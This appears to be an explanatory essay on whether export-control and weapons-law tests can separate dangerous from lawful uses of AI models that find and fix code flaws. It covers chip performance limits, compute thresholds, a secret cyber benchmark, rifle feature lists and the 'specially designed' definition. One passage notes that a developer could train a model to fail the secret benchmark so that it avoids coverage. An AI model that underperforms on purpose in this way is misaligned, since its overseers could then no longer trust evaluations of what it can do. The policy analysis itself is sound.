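# Separating dangerous capability from lawful use in dual-use AI models and their safeguards

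## What the distinction is and why laws draw it

A dual-use tool has both lawful civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Laws seldom ban such tools outright. They try to separate what makes a tool more dangerous from what its lawful users need, so that they can control the danger without restricting ordinary trade. General-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data and used for many tasks their developers never specified, are hard to divide in this way. A common example is a user who gives a model a company's source code and asks it to find and fix the security flaws.

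A request to find vulnerabilities in a company's code may come from one of its engineers or from an intruder who has copied the code and wants a way in, and both can word it identically. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can serve responsible patching or the planning of an attack. The ambiguity remains if the user asks only for a repair, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and the patch shows where the flaw was. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports an argument by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, that defenders also need an explanation of why the fix matters and tests that confirm it works. An intruder can use those too, since the explanation describes what the flaw allows and a test often has to trigger the flaw.

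All of this is ordinary work. OpenAI markets a product to verified defenders for finding, validating and fixing flaws before software ships. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it had put its most capable model into its own security product.

### Features that do both jobs

A capability-raising feature is a property of a tool that increases the harm someone can do with it. A lawful-purpose feature is one the tool has because a lawful use needs it. Sometimes these are separate features. A gun mount on a pickup truck increases the harm the truck can do, but no farmer needs one, so a law can restrict gun mounts without hindering farmers.

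Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in satellite internet terminals. A Starlink terminal provides a fast connection in places with no working ground network, which is useful to both a remote clinic and an army in the field. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) recounts that SpaceX, the maker, sent 5,000 terminals to Ukraine at the start of the war in 2022 and that they were then used in combat. SpaceX stopped sending them, and the US government hastily drew up a contract for a separate service, Starshield, to keep Ukraine supplied. The contract changed the buyer and the terms, but it did not remove the military feature from the civilian terminal, because that feature was the connection itself.

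Software has the same problem. In a test it published, Anthropic ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into a set of software repositories and graded the resulting crashes on five tiers, the fifth being full control over what the program does next. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced only one crash as high as the third tier. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of organisations in April 2026, reached the fifth tier on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Anthropic says it did not train the model for this. It attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at patching flaws. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the crash counts measure only the attacking side. But the link to patching is plausible, since both jobs begin with finding the flaw.

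A law could avoid having to separate dangerous uses from lawful ones by controlling every dual-use tool entirely, or by controlling none. According to Cremean, either approach would harm the United States. Excessive export controls cut the overseas revenue of American companies, disrupt supply chains and strain relations with allies, while weak ones raise the risk that weapons spread without control. Both kinds of harm are large for a tool with as many uses as an AI model. When the US government proposed to control the most advanced models in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) of chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and in the next paragraph promised "tremendous economic and social benefits" from the same technology.

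### How export control works

Much of the law on dual-use tools is export control, which forbids people to send certain goods, software or information abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, according to Cremean, the Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls commercial items that could serve as weapons or help to make them. Commerce acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their present legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

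Under the statute, a dual-use item has both civilian applications and applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover more than dual-use items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, they cover in essence any item that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls.

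The Commerce Control List is central to the EAR. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* breaks it down into ten categories, from nuclear items to propulsion systems and space vehicles. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. BIS created that entry in January 2025 for the most advanced closed AI models. It later said it would not enforce the rule, and then deleted the entry in another rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The EAR can still require a licence for an item that is not on the list, depending on who will use it and for what.

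Many entries on the American control list originate in international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common lists of dual-use goods and arms to control. Each member then writes the agreed entries into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), for example, revised the American list in October 2018 to match what members had agreed at their 2017 meeting. Because every member must agree to a change and then enact it, the process is slow by the standards of software.

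A seller that needs an export licence must identify the item, the buyer and the intended use in an application, then wait for a decision, which may be a refusal. The law firm Dechert, in *New AI Export Controls* (2026), warns companies that the timing of approval can disrupt purchase commitments, deployment schedules and the revenue on which a deal depends. Dechert is writing about the November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns advanced chips in data centres abroad. Under that rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must also obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve that doubt before shipping.

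Kahn notes that giving controlled technology to a noncitizen counts as an export even when both parties are in the United States, so the rule can cover a company's own foreign staff. A seller that cannot tell its customers apart by nationality may have to stop serving all of them. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that differed only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown, and Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported its end on 30 June.

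Online models also strain the idea of an export. The rules developed around transfers of goods or files from one party to another, but when customers use a model over the internet, the model file stays where it is. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is then the model file, the act of producing an answer, or the capability itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, and calls the November 2026 rule a significant exception to that guidance. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the export before anyone can ask whether a model is dangerous enough to control.

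### The example model

A law could apply to several parts of an AI product. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes the model better at one kind of task. A developer can add or remove it without retraining the rest of the model.

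An agent harness is software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and work through many steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model, carries out the tool requests it produces and determines when to stop. With a harness, the model can open a program's files, try a change and see what happens, instead of only writing text about the program.

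A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can build safeguards into the model's weights, such as by training it to refuse harmful requests, or add them outside the weights, such as by checking who holds an account. One common outside safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine such measures, but attackers still get past them at a high rate.

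Suppose a company sells online access to the example model, a product with four parts: general-purpose weights, a cybersecurity adapter, an agent harness and a safety classifier. The company keeps all four on its own servers, though it could sell or publish any of them separately. A customer sends the code-fixing request.

| Part | Its work on the request | If the customer is an intruder |
|---|---|---|
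| Weights | Read the code, recognise flaws, write patches | The same reading shows where to break in |
| Cybersecurity adapter | Helps the model catch flaws it would otherwise miss | More flaws to choose from |
| Agent harness | Opens the files, runs tests, retries until a patch works | Hours of skilled labour saved |
| Safety classifier | Checks the request and the answer | Stops some attacks, and some repairs by honest customers |

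Products on the market come close to this design. In *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, Help Net Security describes a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI tuned for defensive security work and that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. That product combines the extra training with the looser safeguard, while the example model separates them so that a legal test can be applied to one without the other. OpenAI also gives customers it has vetted as defenders fewer classifier refusals on GPT-5.5, so two customers can get different answers from the same weights.

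Nothing in the table is useful only for weapons, as a gun mount is. The adapter seems closest, since poets and accountants have no use for it, but it is most useful to engineers who repair code.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A legal test that sorts tools can wrongly catch lawful work or miss a dangerous tool. Suppose that 1,000 customers send the code-fixing request in identical words, and 10 of them are intruders. A test based only on the wording must either block every request, turning away 990 honest customers, or allow every request, including those from the 10 intruders. Better drafting will not help, because both groups use the same words. A test can do better only if it uses something that differs between them, such as who is asking or whose code it is.

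Better information about the tool can reduce both errors at once when the dangerous feature is distinct. But even the gun mount has a loophole, because a dealer can sell the truck without the mount and leave the buyer to weld one on. Similarly, a company could sell the example model without its adapter, and a customer could train one.

In computer security, blocking defenders can cause some of the same harm as helping intruders. A defender blocked by the law or a classifier leaves a flaw unfixed, and an intruder using another tool may find it. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter that Kahn describes, pointing out that other available models, some of them Chinese, could do similar code reviews. OpenAI also admits that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work. But if a new model finds flaws much faster than its rivals, releasing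 it to everyone at once lets intruders find those flaws before defenders have dealt with them. Anthropic explained its restricted release in April 2026 as a way to give defenders time before similar models became generally available. The harm from denying defenders a tool therefore depends partly on what other tools intruders can already get.

Lawmakers have tried several kinds of test on other goods. Some set a performance threshold or list the features that trigger control. Others depend on what the maker designed the item to do or on its primary purpose, exempt certain lawful functions, or control the item's users instead of the item. Lawmakers wrote most of these tests for things with fewer uses than a general-purpose model, so a specification or design history could often serve as a proxy for danger. Which of these tests, if any, would still separate dangerous capability from lawful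 use in the example model?

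## Thresholds and lists of features

The simplest legal tests rely on properties that an inspector can observe, such as the speed of a chip or the shape of a rifle's stock. Nobody has to establish why the maker built the item or what the buyer wants it for. A seller can often tell from a data sheet whether the law covers an item, and two officials who measure the same item should reach the same result. But lawmakers usually choose a property because it tends to accompany the danger, and a maker can sometimes remove the property while keeping most of the danger.

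### The performance limit on AI chips

The United States controls advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090. BIS introduced the control in October 2022 to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from building AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip that can train a military model can also train a translation model, so the entry depends on how much arithmetic a chip can do. BIS calls this measure total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule:

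TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically complete each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it makes speeds at different precisions comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

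Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate operation as two, so the MacTOPS value is 156 and the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so the TPP is the same. The limit is 4,800, so the A100 falls under the control.

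If BIS limited only total performance, a maker could avoid the limit by cutting a chip in half and selling the two halves. BIS therefore also controls any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 but the same density, so the control would still apply. A maker also cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process, because only area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. A separate paragraph, 3A090.b, sets lower limits for sales to a shorter list of countries.

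Export controls are looser for chips that aren't made for data centres. A graphics card for video games does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip, but most of its buyers only want to play games. A note to the entry therefore exempts any chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the control applies, but exporters can use licence exceptions, one of which replaces the usual application with advance notice to BIS.

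Suppose a chip has a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.5. It needs a licence if it is sold as a data-centre card, but not if the same silicon is sold as a gaming card. The note exempts a large consumer market, but it makes the rule depend on how a chip is sold as well as on its measurements, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

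Chipmakers soon designed chips to stay below the thresholds. The 2022 version of 3A090 covered chips that combined high processing performance with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut the connection to 400 gigabytes per second. It slowed the connection of its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence. In October 2023 BIS replaced the original parameters with simpler ones, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

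Nvidia then made the H20. Its published speed of 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400 in 3A090.b. Its density is about 2.9, below the relevant limit of 3.2. Nvidia also made a version of its RTX 4090 card for gamers in China. It had a TPP of about 4,700, below the limit of 4,800, while the original had about 5,300.

Selling a chip just under a limit does not by itself show that the limit has failed. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so China was getting a chip that was much slower at training models. But the H20 had faster memory than the standard H100, and the formula does not include memory speed. Fast memory matters when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights. The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence anyway, then agreed that summer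 to grant licences.

BIS has since added memory bandwidth to one of its tests. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing sales to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. On AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so close to the limit that BIS appears to have chosen which products to allow and then set the limit to fit them.

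Export controls on computers had the same problem with outdated thresholds before AI. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), now BIS, raised the performance limit for exporting general-purpose processors under a licence exception from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the formula used to calculate performance had by then come to give similar scores to clusters of cheap, widely available processors and to specialised high-performance machines that mattered more to national security. Raising the limit would not have separated the two kinds of machine, so the government adopted a new formula.

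### Lists of features on rifles

Lawmakers can list features when a danger has no obvious unit of measurement. American assault-weapon laws do this for semi-automatic rifles, which fire once and reload themselves at each pull of the trigger. From 1994 to 2004, federal law banned a number of named models. It also banned any other semi-automatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

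- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes below the rifle
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

A manufacturer could comply by reducing the number of listed features to one. Several did so by selling AR-15-type rifles that kept the pistol grip but had no bayonet mount or flash suppressor. These rifles fired the same ammunition at the same rate as the banned versions. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, concluded in 2004 that the listed features had little to do with how the weapons operated.

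Connecticut had a similar two-feature test in 2012, when a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School with a Bushmaster rifle that complied with it. He fired 154 rounds in less than five minutes, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*. The next year the legislature banned that model by name, and a semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine now needs only one listed feature to be banned.

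Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, also has a one-feature test. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Agrees To Address the Constitutionality of 'Assault Weapon' Bans* (2026), the listed features include a pistol grip, a second grip for the other hand, a shroud around the barrel, a muzzle device that reduces recoil, and a folding or adjustable stock. The county also bans many models by name, along with copies of them.

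Makers can still redesign their products to get around a stricter list. California adopted a one-feature test in 1999, but it applied only to rifles with a detachable magazine. Under the state's regulations, a magazine was not detachable if removing it required a tool, and a bullet counted as a tool. Makers fitted a small recessed button that the shooter could press with the tip of a bullet to release the magazine, and these rifles could keep their pistol grips until the state changed the law in 2016.

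### What a pistol grip is for

Critics of these lists argue that the features do not make a rifle deadlier. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bans, points out that a rifle fires the same ammunition at the same rate and speed with or without them. That is true of a single shot, but a pistol grip and a muzzle device help the shooter keep the rifle steady, which affects where the following shots go.

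Judges have disagreed over whether features that make a rifle easier to control are military or useful for self-defence. In *Bianchi v. Brown* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld Maryland's ban on the AR-15 and similar rifles, which Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's majority opinion described as military-style weapons designed for sustained combat and ill-suited to self-defence. On that view, a grip that steadies the rifle in rapid fire adds to its lethality. Judge Julius Richardson's dissent differed mainly over who benefits from such features. He argued that a rifle that is easier to control is also more suitable for defending a home, since an accurate shooter is less likely to hit a bystander.

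The Supreme Court declined to review the Maryland case in 2025, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it should take up the question soon. In June 2026 the court agreed to hear the challenges to the Cook County and Connecticut bans (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review ban on AR-style semi-automatic rifles*). The justices heard the combined case, *Khaya v. Cook County*, on 2 December 2026 and appeared closely divided. CBS News expects a decision by late June or early July 2027.

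Elizabeth Prelogar defended the bans by citing the rifle's capabilities rather than the listed features. WPXI's *Supreme Court seems split on whether to strike down assault weapons bans* reports that she pointed to its low recoil, long-range accuracy, high-velocity ammunition and suitability for large magazines. She argued that a weapon is unusually dangerous if its technical capabilities make it an outlier among arms. A law could set thresholds for some of those properties, such as limits on recoil or muzzle velocity, but the Cook County and Connecticut lists mostly name parts.

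Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a difficulty that applies to both features and thresholds. She said that much of the harm from an AR-15 comes from its semi-automatic action, which it shares with handguns that the court declared protected in 2008. She called this a "line drawing problem" (Gooding, 2026, *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*). If a tool's danger comes mainly from its basic function, banning accessories will not remove the danger, and banning the function will also ban tools that the law means to leave alone.

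The gun owners' lawyers argued instead that the Constitution protects any weapon in common use for lawful purposes. A survey cited in Missoula Current's *Supreme Court appears split over AR-15 ban in gun rights case* found that 25 percent of American gun owners have an AR-15-type rifle. But popularity does not measure danger either. Justice Neil Gorsuch also warned that under this test a legislature might lose the power to regulate a weapon if it waited until people had bought the weapon.

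### Training compute as a substitute for capability

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is a measurable quantity similar to a chip's speed. ECCN 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export a model's weights if its training took 10^26 operations or more.

The rule includes a way to estimate the number of operations. In a simple network, each weight takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when a piece of training data passes forward through the model. Working out how to adjust the weights takes four more operations for each weight. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the example model has 500 billion weights and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11)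 × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, which is just over the limit.

BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance, citing evidence that more compute yields a better model when the design stays the same, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It believed that models below the 10^26 threshold had already shown concerning capabilities, but that controlling them would achieve little because copies were in use around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to lower the barriers to serious harm. BIS therefore based the threshold partly on danger and partly on what the United States could still control.

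Under 4E091, the total included fine-tuning, which is additional training to adapt a finished model, and some of the work behind synthetic data, which is training data that another model produces. Without the synthetic data provision, a company could have trained a large model, used its answers to train a small one and exported the small one freely. If more than 10 percent of the small model's training used unpublished data from one unpublished model, the company had to add the operations used to produce that data and to train the unpublished model. A small model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, mostly on data from the example model, would count as at least 1.4 × 10^26.

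Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. So were models built from them, unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure set by the strongest open model, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25. A closed model was also exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the strongest open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free.

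Like the gun owners' test, that exemption frees a tool from control once it is widely available. The gun owners claim a right to what many people own, while BIS was concerned with whether a control could work in practice. But Gorsuch's worry about waiting too long applies here too, because each stronger open-weight release would have raised the threshold for controlling closed models, however dangerous those models were.

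BIS also defended the exemption on its merits. No known open-weight model had used more than 10^26 operations, and BIS judged that for now the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks, which it promised to keep monitoring.

Companies never had to comply with 4E091. The rule gave them until 15 May 2025, and two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

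The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a lower threshold to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because companies have little to measure under that definition, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The presumption also applies to models whose weights are published.

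The European threshold is easier to correct than the American one was. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of business users, its autonomy or its access to tools. The Commission can also change the threshold. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

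### Whether compute tracks danger

There is a reasonable case for compute thresholds. If a dangerous ability comes from general improvement, a measure of general scale should give some warning of it. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking skill supports this. A developer also sets its compute budget before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

As training methods improve, models just under a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. BIS noted that better algorithms had already given developers of closed models more capability from the same compute. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model performed comparably to leading closed models, used 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D estimate puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a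 third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the first version of 3A090.

Compute also doesn't measure what a model learned. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model on data that excludes anything about hacking or pathogens, and the model would still exceed both limits. A much smaller model trained intensively on computer intrusion could be more useful to a criminal and fall below both limits. Compute is a fair first screen for general-purpose models trained on similar data with similar methods, but it works badly for specialised models and becomes less reliable as developers' methods diverge.

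The total number of training operations also excludes what happens after training. A user can give the finished model more time to work on a problem, or run many copies at once and keep the best result. Both can make it more capable without adding to the total.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The alternative is to test the dangerous ability directly. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14409, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists 1 August as the deadline for defining that term. The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

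Developers take part voluntarily. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to consider whether their release schedules leave room for up to 30 days of government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

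The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published set of hacking tasks would show intruders which techniques the government considers most serious, and realistic tasks might involve flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Developers could also train a model on the questions, either to raise its score or to make it fail those tasks and avoid coverage. If the threshold is known, companies can design products that fall just short of it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

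A secret test is hard to plan around or check. A company can calculate the TPP of a chip or the compute behind a model before it commits any money, but it cannot calculate a model's score on a secret test. Outside researchers cannot find faulty questions or see whether the tasks measure attack, repair or the bug-finding that both require. The NSA also conducts its own cyber operations, so it has both expertise and an interest in the subject. The Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS writes its rules, calls for regulation that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". That standard does not govern a voluntary scheme under an executive order, but a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with it if licences ever depended on the result.

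Some of this conflict is avoidable. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score. The government could also publish which abilities it tests and what level of skill triggers coverage, while keeping the questions secret. Publishing the level would make it easier to design a model that falls just below it, but developers would at least have to limit an ability that matters.

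### The example model under these tests

Suppose the example model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, as in the calculation above. It exceeds the EU threshold and would have exceeded the American one. Yet 4E091 would not have affected the company's ordinary business, because the AI Diffusion rule placed no new restriction on customers who use a model online. The company would have needed a licence only to send the weights abroad, such as to a server in another country.

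The adapter adds almost nothing to the count. Training it on 100 million tokens of security work would take the company at most about 3 × 10^20 operations, or one part in 400,000 of the original training. The harness is ordinary software and involves no training. Changes that matter a great deal to an intruder can therefore leave the results of both compute tests unchanged.

| Change to the example model | ECCN 4E091, while on the list | EU presumption | Cyber benchmark |
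|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cybersecurity adapter | No change | No change | Score may rise |
| Add the agent harness | No change | No change | Score may rise |
| Switch off the safety classifier | No change | No change | Depends on whether testers use the model through the classifier |
| Publish the weights | Control ends | No change | No change |

Publishing a model's weights would have ended control under 4E091 just when anyone, including intruders, could get a copy. BIS accepted that result for the weaker open models of early 2025. It would be much harder to defend for a frontier model, and BIS left itself room to revisit the matter.

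The cyber benchmark measures the danger more directly, but the result depends on what the testers examine. The weights alone might score below the threshold, while the same weights with the adapter and a good harness score above it. If testers examine only the weights, they will underestimate what the product can do. If they add the best harness they can find, the model's status may change whenever someone writes a better one.

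A statute that lists product features might account for the harness as well as the model, but it would also cover ordinary products if any one feature were enough. The list could include running commands on a computer, working for more than eight hours without human help, finding security flaws in code, and writing programs that exploit flaws. The statute would then cover ordinary coding assistants, because they run commands to check their work, and an agent that spends the night sorting a company's invoices.

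A two-feature test would exempt the invoice agent if it sorts without running commands. It would still cover the code-fixing service, which finds flaws and runs tests. The company could then avoid the test by leaving out the harness and letting each customer attach one from another supplier, much as rifle makers left off the bayonet mount. An operator could also easily avoid the eight-hour limit by dividing a long task into seven-hour sessions, each starting from the notes of the last. BIS used performance density to cover chips that makers cut in half, but there is no equivalent measure for sessions.

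Defenders write exploits to test their patches, so exploit writing is not a feature that only attackers need, though it seems the best candidate for one. A statute could exempt small demonstrations and cover only programs that take full control of a machine. This would restrict less defensive work, but a skilled intruder can turn an exempt demonstration into such a program himself.

All these features resemble the pistol grip more than the gun mount. Running commands gives the model more control over its work, and long sessions let it keep trying after a failure. Both help engineers repair large programs and intruders break into them. A well-made benchmark could still identify the example model as unusually capable, as Prelogar proposed to do with rifles, and a government might reasonably want to examine such a model before its release. But the 990 honest customers and the 10 intruders who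 send the code-fixing request all use the same weights, so no threshold can separate them.

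## Design tests: "specially designed" and "required"

Some entries on the American control list depend on how an item came to have its properties, and occasionally on what its developer intended. Unlike a threshold, such a test could treat two equally powerful tools differently because their makers developed them for different jobs. The EAR use "specially designed" for goods and software, and "required" mainly for technical information.

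BIS uses "specially designed" and "required" where a complete list would be impractical. ECCN 9A610.x covers parts "specially designed" for military aircraft, so the entry doesn't have to list every valve and bracket. If an entry contains neither term, exporters can ignore both tests.

### What "specially designed" catches

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, paragraph (a) of the definition of "specially designed" covers a wide range of items, and paragraph (b) then excludes some of them. The State Department's rule for weapons, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, has the same structure and much of the same wording.

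Under paragraph (a)(1), an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in the entry. Development covers every stage before serial production, from early research to testing prototypes.

BIS illustrates this with a garage door opener. ECCN 1A007 controls devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. The opener sends a coded signal that triggers another device, which someone could connect to a detonator. BIS still places the opener outside the entry because it works only at short range and its coding is simpler than a detonating device usually needs. The entry would cover a transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps, because those properties have a "direct and proximate causal relationship"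 with the controlled function.

However, range and coding are matters of degree, and only the blasting-cap signal is a feature that no homeowner needs. A maker that improved range and coding would bring its garage door opener closer to what the entry covers, even if it intended the opener only for garages. Paragraph (a)(1) therefore sets a kind of threshold without giving a number.

Paragraph (a)(2) is much wider. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a controlled commodity or a weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) explains that a simple part may be essential to repairing a sophisticated machine or keeping it running.

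An end item is a finished product ready for its intended use, such as an aircraft, a computer or a firearm. Neither (a)(2) nor paragraph (b) mentions end items, so (a)(1) is the only test for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes (a)(1) as both the catch and the release for end items. This makes sense for machines. A part gets its importance from the product it goes into, so BIS catches nearly every part and then releases the harmless ones. A finished aircraft is caught only if its own properties qualify it, so it needs no separate release. However, the maker of an end item cannot escape control by proving that it intended the item for a civilian market.

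### What paragraph (b) releases

An exporter needs only one of the six releases. In the table, "ordinary products" are those that the list does not control, or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Release | What it lets out | What the exporter relies on |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Items that the Commerce, State and Defense Departments agree do not need this control | A government ruling |
| (b)(2) | Screws, washers, springs, solder and similar small parts | The kind of part |
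| (b)(3) | Items equivalent to those in ordinary products | Products already in production |
| (b)(4) | Items developed for both controlled and ordinary products | Development records |
| (b)(5) | General-purpose items, developed for no particular product or type of product | Development records |
| (b)(6) | Items developed only for ordinary products | Development records |

An item's history does not affect whether release (b)(3) applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft. If a company changes the pump's shape only to fit it into a military aircraft, the pump is still equivalent to the original and the release applies. If the company also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at higher pressure, the release no longer applies. A part that began in a weapon can also lose its controlled status once it goes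 into ordinary pick-up trucks.

Releases (b)(4) to (b)(6) depend on what the developer knew, and the exporter must prove it with documents from the time of development. BIS's examples are contracts, concept designs, marketing plans and declarations in patent applications. A statement written after launch does not qualify, and an exporter without records cannot use these releases.

A part developed for both civil and military machines keeps its release even if armies later become its main buyers. In the 2013 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that the government therefore has to name an item on the list if the item is so significant that its designer's intention should not matter.

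### Why BIS wrote the definition, and what industry disliked

Before October 2013, the EAR defined "specially designed" only for missile technology, and companies interpreted the term themselves for other items. Some applied the missile definition to all their products, and others treated any item they had slightly altered for a controlled product as specially designed, so firms with similar goods followed different rules. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected the narrowest reading, which covered only items with no other use. The case, *United States v. Lachman*, concerned a control panel for an industrial press exported to India.

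The definition was part of a reform that moved less sensitive military items from the State Department's list to the Commerce list. BIS did not want to decontrol any of their parts by accident, so it needed a phrase that would catch parts nobody had listed. It also wanted ten people with the same facts to reach the same answer. BIS chose a catch-and-release definition because it found exclusions easier to describe than inclusions.

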